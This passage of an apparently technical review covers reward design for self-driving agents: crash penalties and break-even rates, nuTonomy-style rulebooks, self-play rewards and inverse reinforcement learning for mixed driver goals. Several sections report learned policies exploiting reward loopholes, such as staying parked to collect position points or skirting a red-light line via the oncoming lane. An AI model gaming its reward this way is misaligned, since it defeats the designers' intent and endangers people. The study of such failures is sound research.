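| Turning at an intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |

The first reward was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for every metre towards the destination and takes off 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. The second charges 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, which a car travelling at 60 km/h earns back in under two tenths of a second. The racing reward has no collision penalty at all, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the safety standards of real roads. (For the crowd task their appendix prints a crash score of −516,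 but the reward as they describe it gives −2,342, and only that figure leads to the result they report.)

The two rewards that passed got a finer test. Suppose the car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Knox and colleagues looked for the p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

parked score = p × completed score + (1 − p) × crash score

The *indifference point*, as the researchers call it, is the success rate p at which attempting a manoeuvre earns the same reward on average as not attempting it. For the turn at the intersection, the equation is −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is 0.835. Attempting the turn therefore earns more on average than not attempting it, even if the car crashes on 16 percent of its attempts. Because the turn is about 20 metres long, this comes to one collision every 0.11 km. For the crowd task, it is one every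 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. They got roughly one collision every 2,000 km. Under each of the nine rewards, a car that crashes this often still scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

The human figures are rough, and Knox and colleagues offer them only as loose bounds on what Americans accept, since the law allows 16-year-olds to drive but prohibits drunk driving. They also had to assume trip lengths and speeds where the publications gave none. Better assumptions would change the numbers, but they could hardly close a gap of 2,000 to 1.

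### How large must the penalty be?

Take a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of 100 points for a crash, and a trip of 10 km. A completed trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and a parked car scores 0. At the indifference point,

10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, so p = 95/105, or about 0.905.

The car completes 9.5 trips for every crash. It covers 95 km on those trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so it crashes once every 100 km.

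The answer equals the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, and it always does. With a trip of L km, a reward of r per km and a penalty of C,

p × rL + (1 − p) × (rL/2 − C) = 0

p/(1 − p) = C/(rL) − 1/2

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 1/2) × L = C/r

The break-even point does not depend on the length of the trip, and it would be the same if the crash did not happen halfway. At break-even, the car earns as many points between two crashes as it loses in one.

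The formula assumes that a parked car scores zero. If the reward also penalizes standing still, a collision penalty that looks severe may have little effect. In the crowd task, the penalty for a collision is about 2,300 points, but completing a 40-metre trip scores 89 points more than waiting for the time limit, or about 2,200 more per kilometre. Driving therefore scores about the same as waiting when the car has roughly one collision per kilometre.

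*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and up to one crash per 24,800 km in harder places such as San Francisco. If the car earns 1 point per kilometre, a designer who wants it to stay parked unless it can match the national rate would need a penalty of 800,000 points per crash. One could argue for a lower penalty, because people who crash at the average rate still find driving well worthwhile, so they must break even at a higher crash rate. But even a drunk teenager's crash rate corresponds to a penalty of about 2,000 points.

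A penalty of 800,000 points per crash makes learning very hard. A beginner crashes constantly, so it first learns that parking scores 0 while driving scores far below 0. Parking is the right choice for a car that drives this badly, and it is still the right choice when the car has improved to one crash per 100,000 km, because the car then earns 100,000 points for every 800,000 it loses. A learner that improves its policy in small steps may therefore settle on not moving and never get the practice it needs. The feedback also becomes erratic. On 10 km trips, a car that meets the standard crashes once in 80,000 trips, so thousands of trips in a row score 10 points each and then one scores about −800,000.

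Knox and colleagues accept that this is a difficulty but deny that it justifies a low penalty. The reward is supposed to define the task, and the task stays the same even if the learner is bad at it. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

### A wrong weight or a wrong formula?

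Increasing one number, the penalty, would correct every ranking of the three trips in the table. The audit therefore shows that the designers chose bad weights. This is a different problem from the one in the theorem, which says that some rankings of policies match no weighted sum.

Research teams seldom had a principled way to choose the reward. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits the learning program and training time the team used. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of driving were worth a dollar to everyone concerned, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million km.

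No choice of weights can fix a reward that measures the wrong things. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded cars for driving in a certain manner, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as for results. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Even progress is hard to measure. A taxi that always stops halfway covers the same distance on average as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the others. A reward for distance therefore gives them the same score, but hardly any passenger would choose the first.

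Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same habits three years later. Most of the rewards they reviewed simply added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Others weighted the terms, usually by hand. The simplest collision term was a flat penalty, the same for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the rewards changed with the driving context, such as the weather. One project ranked its goals by importance instead of weighting them, and Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a more developed version of this.

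### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy told its cars what to do. A *rule* is a function that takes everything that happens on a trip, including other road users' movements, and returns a number for how badly the car broke the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds above 45 km/h. A rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking reduces the violation even when the car cannot avoid a collision.

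A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One trip is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. If the designers rank all the rules in a single line, the order is lexicographic. They can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, and then some trips are not comparable and the engineers may choose between them. Or they can give two rules equal rank and merge them, for instance into a weighted sum, so a rulebook may still contain weights within a rank.

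Censi and colleagues tried different rankings in nuTonomy's planning software. In one test, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The engineers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault above avoiding those that were someone else's. This time the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The engineers got this result without tuning a weight, but they had to decide that blame matters more than the force of the impact. Censi and colleagues think that national regulations should set such priorities after public debate.

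The company's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in a dozen or so priority groups. In their taxi example, human safety has the highest priority, and comfort and progress have the lowest.

Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car's risk rises as soon as it starts moving, so this order, like any strict priority for safety, would forbid driving if taken literally.

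The nuTonomy cars did drive, and the definitions of their rules suggest why. The rules score predicted trips rather than probabilities. If the planner predicts ten routes without a collision, all ten score zero on the collision rule, and the planner chooses between them using the lower-priority rules. Some rules also have a built-in tolerance. For example, the rule for passing a stationary vehicle penalises the car only for coming closer than a set distance. A designer who sets that distance at 1 metre instead of 2 accepts more risk in return for easier progress, much as someone who lowers a collision penalty does. This distance is a threshold, although Abouelazm and colleagues praise rulebooks for doing without thresholds.

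### Driving rewards since 2025

Recent systems still mostly use a single hand-written reward, though some construct it differently. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) attribute a training failure to adding up many reward terms. They took a popular reward with points for speed, position and orientation, and quadrupled the number of samples that the learner averages over in each update. This should make learning steadier, but the car's driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes it had learned not to drive, because a stationary car still collects points for position and orientation. Some cars also learned to wait at green lights, because the reward gives points for standing still at red ones.

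The researchers' replacement reward gives points only for progress along the route, 100 in all. Speeding and other lesser offences multiply the points for that moment by a factor below 1. A collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 more point. With this reward, the larger updates raised the score from 21 to 38, and with far more training it reached 64. The reward has no term for arriving early, so the car learns to drive fast only because of the discount factor.

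Jaeger and colleagues keep the final penalty small so that a beginner does not lose points by setting off. Knox and colleagues reject this reasoning. Jaeger and colleagues' reward fails the audit's first test because it gives a car that crashes halfway 49 points and a parked car 0. A crash also loses fewer points the later it happens. Before discounting, a collision at the start forfeits nearly all of the 100 points, while one with 5 percent of the route left forfeits 5 points plus the penalty.

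Another approach trains one policy on many rewards. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driver on 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow, with no human data. In *self-play*, the other cars run the same policy as the learner. The trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed this design on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They drew separate reward weights for each simulated car and gave them to the policy as inputs, so training included both drivers who avoid collisions above all else and drivers who largely ignore them. For testing, they fixed every weight at its maximum. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights in training and fixes them afterwards, so the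 finished car again drives by one reward.

The fixed weights of Sisask and colleagues would not satisfy Knox and colleagues either. At 50 km/h, their car passes a waypoint worth 0.25 points about every 70 metres, and it loses at most 2.4 points for a collision. It therefore breaks even if it collides once every 600 to 700 metres. Yet in tests on CARLA, the better of their two models hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's model did.

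A break-even point determines when a car should stay parked, not how well it will drive once it sets off. A collision loses points and can end the trip, so even a small penalty teaches a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without losing much time. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely takes longer. In the airport example, Careful beats Fast only if one collision counts for more than 5,000 minutes of travel. A penalty equivalent to 650 metres of driving counts for less than a minute, and losing the rest of the trip adds at most half an hour, so a taxi with these weights would drive Fast.

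The new rewards also have loopholes. Sisask and colleagues' simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes a car for crossing it. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car drove around the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward for reaching the goal without collisions or leaving the road with a longer one that adds comfort and lane position. After 100 billion steps of training, cars with either reward seldom caused collisions among copies of themselves, but even the extra terms did not make them cope well with traffic that followed a standard model of human driving. To address this problem, *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would.

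Adding recordings of real drivers to training can reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9 percent of tests against simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8 percent, though three hours cut it only to 21.8 percent. Cars trained on 10,000 maps with no human data had the lowest rate, 3.2 percent.

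## What does a learner infer when careful and fast drivers are pooled?

Most IRL methods treat all demonstrators alike. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), this includes earlier methods that learn rewards and constraints together. A small example shows how this affects the result when some drivers are careful and others are fast.

### Three speeds, one weight

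On each stretch of an open motorway, a driver chooses to travel at 20, 25 or 30 metres per second (45, 56 or 67 miles an hour). Half the drivers are careful and have a weight of −0.2 on speed, so each extra metre per second lowers their reward by 0.2. Going 5 metres per second faster therefore lowers their reward by 1, and under the maximum-entropy model they choose each speed e (about 2.7) times as often as the next one up. The other half are fast drivers, with a weight of +0.2. The last two columns of the table show what two learners predict after seeing the choices of both groups together.

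| Speed (m/s) | Careful drivers | Fast drivers | Pooled | Learner with one weight on speed | Learner with a separate reward for each speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.378 | 0.333 | 0.378 |
| 25 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.378 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

The first learner has a single feature, speed, so its predicted average speed must match the recorded average. Careful drivers average 22.1 and fast drivers 27.9, so the pooled average is 25. The only weight that gives an average of 25 is zero, which makes all three speeds equally likely. A weight of zero implies that no driver cares about speed, but every driver does. More recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate of zero more certain.

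The weights cancel exactly because the two groups are mirror images. In general, the fit doesn't recover the average of the drivers' weights. Suppose half the drivers have a weight of −0.4 and the other half are indifferent to speed. The average weight is −0.2, but the learner infers about −0.14. The first group already drives at 20 on 87 percent of stretches, so a stronger dislike of speed would barely lower their average speed.

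The one-weight learner predicts that drivers choose 25 a third of the time, but they choose it only a quarter of the time. An engineer who noticed this mismatch would probably conclude that the reward was too simple and try a more flexible one.

### A reward that fits anything

The most flexible reward gives each speed its own number. Setting each number to the logarithm of that speed's observed probability gives −0.97 for 20, −1.41 for 25 and −0.97 for 30. The maximum-entropy model exponentiates these rewards, so it reproduces the pooled frequencies exactly.

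Rawat and Rust call this a "trivial estimator" and note that it also works when choices have later consequences. Under this reward, every state has a value of zero, so looking ahead doesn't change the predicted choices. The estimator can fit any behaviour in which each action has some chance of occurring, whether it comes from one driver or many with different goals. A perfect fit to pooled behaviour is therefore not evidence that the drivers shared a goal.

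The fitted numbers describe a driver who likes 20 and 30 equally and dislikes 25. No driver in the example has these preferences, because both groups rank 25 second.

The fit also fails to capture that a careful driver stays careful. If someone drives three stretches, the pooled policy gives three slow choices in a row a probability of 0.378³, or 0.054. The true probability is 0.148, the average of 0.665³ for a careful driver and 0.090³ for a fast one. After two slow choices, the driver is almost certainly careful and the true probability of a third is 0.655, but the pooled policy still gives 0.378.

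This assumes that the state does not record past choices. If it did, the same method could assign a high reward to driving slowly after two slow stretches, and the model would also get the sequences right. But it would describe drivers as liking to repeat their choices rather than liking a particular speed.

Economists attribute the apparent randomness in a person's choices to influences that the person knows about and the researcher doesn't. The standard econometric model assumes that these influences are drawn anew for every choice. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made for ease of computation. A lasting taste for low speeds violates it, because that taste is an unseen influence that carries over from one choice to the next.

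### Taking the pooled reward to another road

A traffic planner who needs only the share of cars at each speed on this motorway can use the flexible reward safely. But its predictions go wrong if roadworks rule out 30. Most fast drivers then move to 25, their second choice, while careful drivers mostly stay at 20, so half of all choices are 20 and half are 25. The reward keeps 20 and 25 in their old ratio and predicts 61 percent at 20 and 39 percent at 25. It cannot represent that the drivers who favoured 30 also preferred 25 to 20.

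The one-weight learner correctly predicts an even split between the two speeds at the roadworks, but only because the example is symmetrical. On a road that also allows 35 metres per second, it predicts that drivers choose 35 a quarter of the time, when the true share is 34 percent. The flexible reward has no number for 35.

When choices do have later consequences, the recipe causes a further error, even with a single driver. Rawat and Rust show that it gives the true reward shifted by a potential, which is the value of each state. The fitted reward for an action therefore includes the value of what that action led to on the old road. Suppose a driver speeds up to 30 before a junction to catch a green light. The fitted reward treats the benefit of catching the light as a benefit of the speed itself. On a road without traffic lights, it would still favour 30, even though she would have no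 reason to speed up.

### How much do real drivers' rewards differ?

In *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Dolan and Lee asked four people to drive the same car around the same obstacles on a closed course, to isolate differences between drivers. They told each person to drive the way they would like an autonomous car to drive them. From four runs per person on each obstacle layout, they learned five weights that add up to 1, including one that penalises leaving the centre of the lane and one that penalises passing close to an obstacle.

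| Driver | Leaving the centre, one obstacle | Leaving the centre, two obstacles | Closeness, one obstacle | Closeness, two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Driver 4 seems to care five times as much as driver 1 about staying in the centre when there is one obstacle, but driver 1 seems to care more when there is an obstacle on each side. The weights differ greatly between drivers, and also for the same driver across situations. Some of these differences may be artifacts of the method, which picks the most even set of weights when several sets can produce the same path.

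The rewards also transferred badly. Gu and colleagues applied the weights learned on the one-obstacle layout to a layout with two obstacles on the same side. The average path error rose from 0.12 to 0.49 metres, and the speed error from 0.23 to 3.4 metres per second. They attribute this to the randomness of human driving and the small amount of data. Another possibility is that five weights cannot describe how one person drives on different layouts. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, expected a weighted sum to have this limitation and learned separate rewards for straight and curvy roads.

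In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) learned a reward for each of 42 drivers from everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used stretches of at least 30 seconds in which the driver followed another car. Each reward was a table of 25 numbers, one for every combination of five speed ranges and five distance ranges, so it was nearly as flexible as the table in the three-speed example. They sorted the drivers into four groups by their tables. The first group preferred high speeds and short gaps. Two groups preferred 28 to 33 metres per second, one with a longer gap than the other. The fourth drove slowly and close to the car in front.

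This is weaker evidence of different tastes than it looks because, as Sheng and colleagues note, people usually drive slowly and close together in heavy traffic. The drivers in the fourth group may just commute at rush hour. Their reward table has no entry for how busy the road is, so driving caused by congestion would be counted as a preference.

Sheng and colleagues also have some evidence that individual styles persist. For seven other drivers, they guessed each driver's group from a few recordings and compared the guess with the group implied by a reward learned from the rest of that driver's recordings. With six, eight or nine recordings, the two matched for six of the seven drivers. A regular commute on the same road could also produce this consistency.

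### One reward against a hundred

Drivers with different reward weights may still drive alike, so a better test is whether learning a separate reward for each driver improves predictions. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on recordings from 640 metres of a Los Angeles motorway on one morning. They learned one shared reward from 20 vehicles and a personal reward for each of 100 vehicles, using the same features: speed, acceleration, jerkiness, gaps to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and how hard the driver made others brake. For each five-second segment of driving, they took the three most likely trajectories under the reward. They measured error as the distance from the vehicle's true final position to the nearest of the three predicted final positions.

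| Model | Average error after five seconds (metres) |
|---|---|
| Personal rewards | 2.07 |
| One shared reward | 2.68 |
| Standard traffic-simulation rules | 4.50 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 |

The personal rewards had 23 percent less error than the shared one, a difference far too large to be chance. But the shared reward alone accounts for three quarters of the improvement over the traffic-simulation rules. On an ordinary stretch of motorway, most of the behaviour these features can predict seems to be common to all drivers.

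The 23 percent is probably an overestimate of how much drivers differ. Each vehicle crossed the section in 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut each crossing into 50 five-second pieces, 35 for learning and 15 for testing. That many pieces can fit only if they overlap, so each personal reward was tested on moments that were partly in its learning data. The shared reward was tested on at least 80 vehicles that were not in its learning data. Some of the personal rewards' advantage must come from fitting that minute of traffic rather than that driver.

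When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded movements of surrounding cars with forecasts, the error also increased more for personal rewards than for the shared reward. It was still lower for personal rewards, at 2.32 metres compared with 2.72.

Huang and colleagues set the weight on collisions to −10 by hand for every driver, because their model was more accurate that way than when it learned the weight. Their comparison therefore covers differences in speed, comfort and following distance, but it does not show whether drivers differ in how much time they would give up to avoid a crash.

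### When the model of the driver is wrong

Treating careful and fast drivers as one kind is an example of *misspecification*, which means the learner has a wrong assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which wrong assumptions are harmless. An assumption is harmless if the learned reward is always equivalent to the demonstrator's true reward. The paper considers two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies alike.

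A learner that assumes demonstrators always act optimally tolerates no mismatch by either standard. A learner that makes the usual assumption, that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, tolerates some. By the weaker standard, the demonstrator need only take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. By the stricter standard, the learner can be wrong only about how consistently the demonstrator favours better actions.

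Skalse and Abate's conditions assume one true reward, which a pool of drivers lacks, but we can check the conditions against each group's reward separately. Suppose 60 percent of the motorway drivers are careful. The pooled choices are then 20 with probability 0.435, 25 with probability 0.245 and 30 with probability 0.320. The most common choice is the careful drivers' favourite, so the flexible reward meets the weaker standard for them. A car that maximised this reward would drive at 20, the speed that the other 40 percent like least. The reward fails the stricter standard for both groups because it ranks 25 last. If the groups are the same size, it also fails the weaker standard, since 20 and 30 tie for first.

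Some wrong assumptions mislead a learner even when it observes only one driver. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that most models of behaviour are not robust to errors in the discount factor or in the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose a driver minds a close pass as much as a 10-second delay. Pulling out will save her 12 seconds a little later, which she discounts by 0.9 to 10.8, so she pulls out. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.5 values the saving at 6 seconds and infers that she minds a close pass less than a 6-second delay. It then wrongly predicts that she will pull out on a road where doing so saves 8 seconds immediately. Wrong beliefs about the road have a similar effect. If she slows down because she thinks a bend is icy, a learner that assumes the road is dry will infer that she dislikes speed.

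These first results treat rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't show whether a small mistake about the driver leads to only a small mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error and find that very mild misspecification can make it very large. They do not estimate how often driving data produce such errors.

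There is evidence against the usual assumption that human drivers plan by adding up rewards into the indefinite future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 47 people driving on a simulated three-lane highway, where driving faster earned points more quickly and a crash ended the run. A standard method that makes this assumption predicted 62.9 percent of their actions in traffic scenarios held back for testing. Kim and colleagues' method instead assumes that people add up rewards over only the next 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, depending on the traffic, and rely on a rough estimate for anything later. It predicted 71.8 percent of the actions, although the reward it learned was consistent with the standard method's.

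Everyone in that experiment played for the same points. Measures of foresight taken from the models in this and a similar pedestrian task correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. Two people who want the same thing can thus drive differently because one looks further ahead. An engineer who learns a reward for each, assuming that both plan alike, may wrongly infer that they have different goals.

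## Can the separate goals be recovered from unlabelled demonstrations?

A learner that knew which motorway drivers were careful and which were fast could fit a reward to each group, as Abbeel and Ng did for their five driving styles. It could also sort the drivers into groups if it already knew the two rewards. Unlabelled recordings include neither the groups nor the rewards, so *multi-intention IRL* estimates both together, usually by guessing the rewards, using the guess to sort the drivers, and then improving the rewards.

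### Guess, sort and refit

The usual model is a *mixture*. It assumes that each recording serves one of K goals, that goal k accounts for a share ρₖ of the recordings, and that each goal has its own reward weights wₖ. The probability of a recording is then

P(recording) = ρ₁ P(recording | w₁) + … + ρₖ P(recording | wₖ)

with one term for each goal. The standard way to fit such a model is an algorithm called *expectation-maximisation*, or EM. Babes and colleagues first applied it to IRL in 2011, according to Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*. The algorithm starts from a guess at the shares and rewards, and repeats three steps:

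1. For each recording, calculate the probability that it serves each goal. This is the goal's term in the sum above, divided by the whole sum.
2. Set each goal's share to the average of these probabilities.
3. Refit each goal's reward to all the recordings, counting each recording in proportion to its probability of serving that goal.

Suppose the learner sees a great many motorway drivers each choose a speed three times. Half are careful, with a true weight on speed of −0.2, and half are fast, with a true weight of +0.2. The learner starts by guessing weights of −0.1 and +0.1 and equal numbers of each type. Under this guess, a driver who chose 20 all three times is careful with probability 95 percent, and one who chose 20 once and 25 twice is careful with probability 73 percent. Refitting with these probabilities moves the weights to −0.157 and +0.157. The next two rounds give ±0.189 and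 ±0.198, close to the true weights.

EM does not always work this well. If both weights start at zero, it assigns every driver an equal probability of being careful or fast. Both refits then use the same data and return zero again, so the algorithm never leaves the pooled solution.

### How much driving reveals a goal?

Even a learner that knows the true rewards needs to see enough of a driver's choices to tell which group the driver belongs to. Careful drivers choose 20 about 7.4 times as often as fast drivers do (0.665 against 0.090). If the groups are the same size, a driver who chooses 20 once has an 88 percent probability of being careful. Each further choice of 20 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so after three such choices the probability is 99.75 percent. A choice of 25 leaves the odds unchanged, because both groups choose it equally often.

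Most drivers are harder to classify, since a careful driver chooses 20 three times in a row only 29 percent of the time. A learner that assigned each driver to the likelier group, breaking ties at random, would misclassify about 21 percent of drivers after one choice and 9 percent after three.

Very short recordings also make it impossible to find the rewards. If the learner sees only one choice per driver, it can't distinguish the true mixture from one in which 37 percent of drivers have a weight of −0.3 and 63 percent have a weight of +0.14. Both mixtures produce the same proportion of each speed, so data from millions of drivers wouldn't help. With three choices per driver, the learner can distinguish them, because 14.8 percent of drivers choose a speed of 20 all three times in the true mixture and 18.0 percent do in the other. A record of each driver's whole trip would provide these repeated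 choices, unlike a camera over one stretch of motorway.

### Clustering before learning rewards

Starting EM from random rewards often leads to a poor solution that no small change improves. LiMIIRL, the method of Snoswell and colleagues, avoids this by first clustering the recordings by their feature totals. On the motorway, this would group the drivers by average speed. LiMIIRL then fits a reward to each cluster and starts EM from these rewards.

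Snoswell and colleagues tested the method on a grid with three kinds of ground, such as water, dirt and grass. An agent crosses from the bottom to the top and loses 1 point for each step on its preferred ground and 10 for each step on the others. They gave the learner 100 unlabelled crossings and the number of goals, which was three. They repeated the test on 100 random grids.

| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Sorting error | Regret |
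|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 17.2 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters | 3.4 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels, no EM | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

A sorting error of 0 is perfect, and chance would give about 1. To calculate the regret, Snoswell and colleagues pair the learned rewards with the true ones in the most favourable way, then measure how many points an agent loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Clustering the demonstrations first did as well as having the true labels.

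The solutions from random starts fitted held-out crossings about as well as the others, although their rewards were much worse. An engineer with real recordings can measure the fit but not the regret, since nobody knows the true rewards, so she could accept a poor set of rewards without knowing it.

Snoswell and colleagues also prove that the clustered starting point is nearly optimal if the styles are well separated and the clustering puts most recordings in the right group. "Nearly optimal" here means only that another round of EM would hardly change the assignments, so the rewards could still be wrong.

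They then applied the method to real taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, recorded in 2013 and 2014. The road map had 292,604 segments, and the 24 features measured how many kilometres each trip covered on each type of road, by number of lanes and by region of the city. A separate clustering method suggested about three groups. The researchers trained on 1,000 trips and tested on 8,000, and repeated this eight times. They estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits. Most also preferred routes through the northern and western suburbs, perhaps because a ring road runs through them. The remaining rewards favoured the eastern suburbs or roads other than highways.

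This is weak evidence of different goals. A taxi goes through the eastern suburbs if its passenger lives there, so clustering trips by the kilometres driven in each region may largely sort them by destination. Snoswell and colleagues say the Porto data substantially violate their assumption of separate clusters. Their results table also compares only different ways of initialising the mixture, so it doesn't show whether three rewards predict routes better than one.

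### How many goals are there?

Both methods require someone to choose K. Adding another goal to a mixture can never worsen the best possible fit to the training data, so that fit alone is a poor way to choose K. Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing on held-out recordings or using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter.

Another approach lets the number of goals change during learning. Choi and Kim did this in 2012 for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to rewards computed by neural networks. Both build on a model known as the *Chinese restaurant process*, after the image of customers choosing tables. Among M recordings, the initial probabilities for any one of them are

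P(join goal k) = (number of other recordings with goal k) / (M − 1 + α)

P(start a new goal) = α / (M − 1 + α)

The algorithm multiplies each probability by how well that goal's reward explains the recording, and rescales the results so they add up to one. It then draws the recording's goal at random from these probabilities and updates the rewards. It goes through the recordings many times, removing any goal that no longer has recordings. The designer must set α, but not K.

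Bighashdel and colleagues tested this on grids with up to six different rewards. They compared their adaptive method with versions that always assumed two goals or always assumed five. The fixed versions did worse when their number was too high or too low, while the adaptive version was less sensitive to the true number. It also had lower regret than the methods of Babes and colleagues and of Choi and Kim, especially when the true rewards weren't weighted sums of the features. None of the tests involved driving.

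The adaptive method still depends on the designer's expectations. With three true goals and 16 demonstrations of each, it worked best with α between 0.5 and 1. It found fewer goals at lower values and more at higher values, and regret rose in both cases. Without any information about behaviour, the seating rule would divide the 48 demonstrations among an average of 2.9 goals if α is 0.5 and 4.5 if α is 1. The method therefore worked best when α already implied roughly the right number of goals. At α = 1, the average also grows with the size of the data, to 7.5 goals for 1,000 demonstrations and 14.4 for a million, even if they all come from the same population of drivers. Clear evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh this tendency, but overlapping driving styles may not provide it.

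### Sorting by behaviour alone

Later methods replace hand-picked features with neural networks. InfoGAIL, which Li, Song and Ermon introduced in 2017, trains a single policy to imitate all the demonstrators. The policy receives a hidden code, drawn at random from K values, as an extra input. Training rewards the policy when an observer could work out the code from the trajectory, which encourages each value to produce a recognisable driving style. One value might produce careful driving and another fast driving, and an engineer could select a style by setting the code. The engineer has to choose K in advance, as in a basic mixture.

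Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods learn to sort behaviour and to reproduce it in one process. If the policy never learns to imitate some style, the sorting suffers too, and it is hard to tell which part failed. Their own method, CoMI-IRL, separates the two:

1. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers. Training brings together two slightly different readings of the same recording, made with random parts of the network switched off, and pushes different recordings apart.
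2. The algorithm links each recording to those most similar to it. If the links form separate islands, each island is a cluster. Otherwise the algorithm looks for densely linked groups under many settings, and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly.
3. An ordinary single-goal method learns a reward for each cluster.

The researchers tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from a trained policy for each goal. The two robot arms had six target positions each, and the other three robots had to move forwards, move backwards or keep their balance. The main comparison was with Ess-InfoGAIL, a later variant of InfoGAIL that also needs a few labelled examples. The table shows how well each method's groups matched the true goals, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. K-means is a simple, standard clustering method.

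| Robot | True goals | K-means, given the number | Ess-InfoGAIL, given the number | Ess-InfoGAIL, told 12 | CoMI-IRL, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 6 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Pushing arm | 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| One-legged hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Running "cheetah" | 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

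CoMI-IRL sorted the recordings at least as well as the other methods on every robot, without being told the number of goals. K-means matched it on the pushing arm and the hopper, where the raw recordings were already easy to separate. Mone and colleagues also tried a simplified method of the restaurant type. It sorted no better than chance on four of the robots, and it put every recording in one group on the reaching arm and the hopper. They estimated that a version with full planning would take about 50 hours per round.

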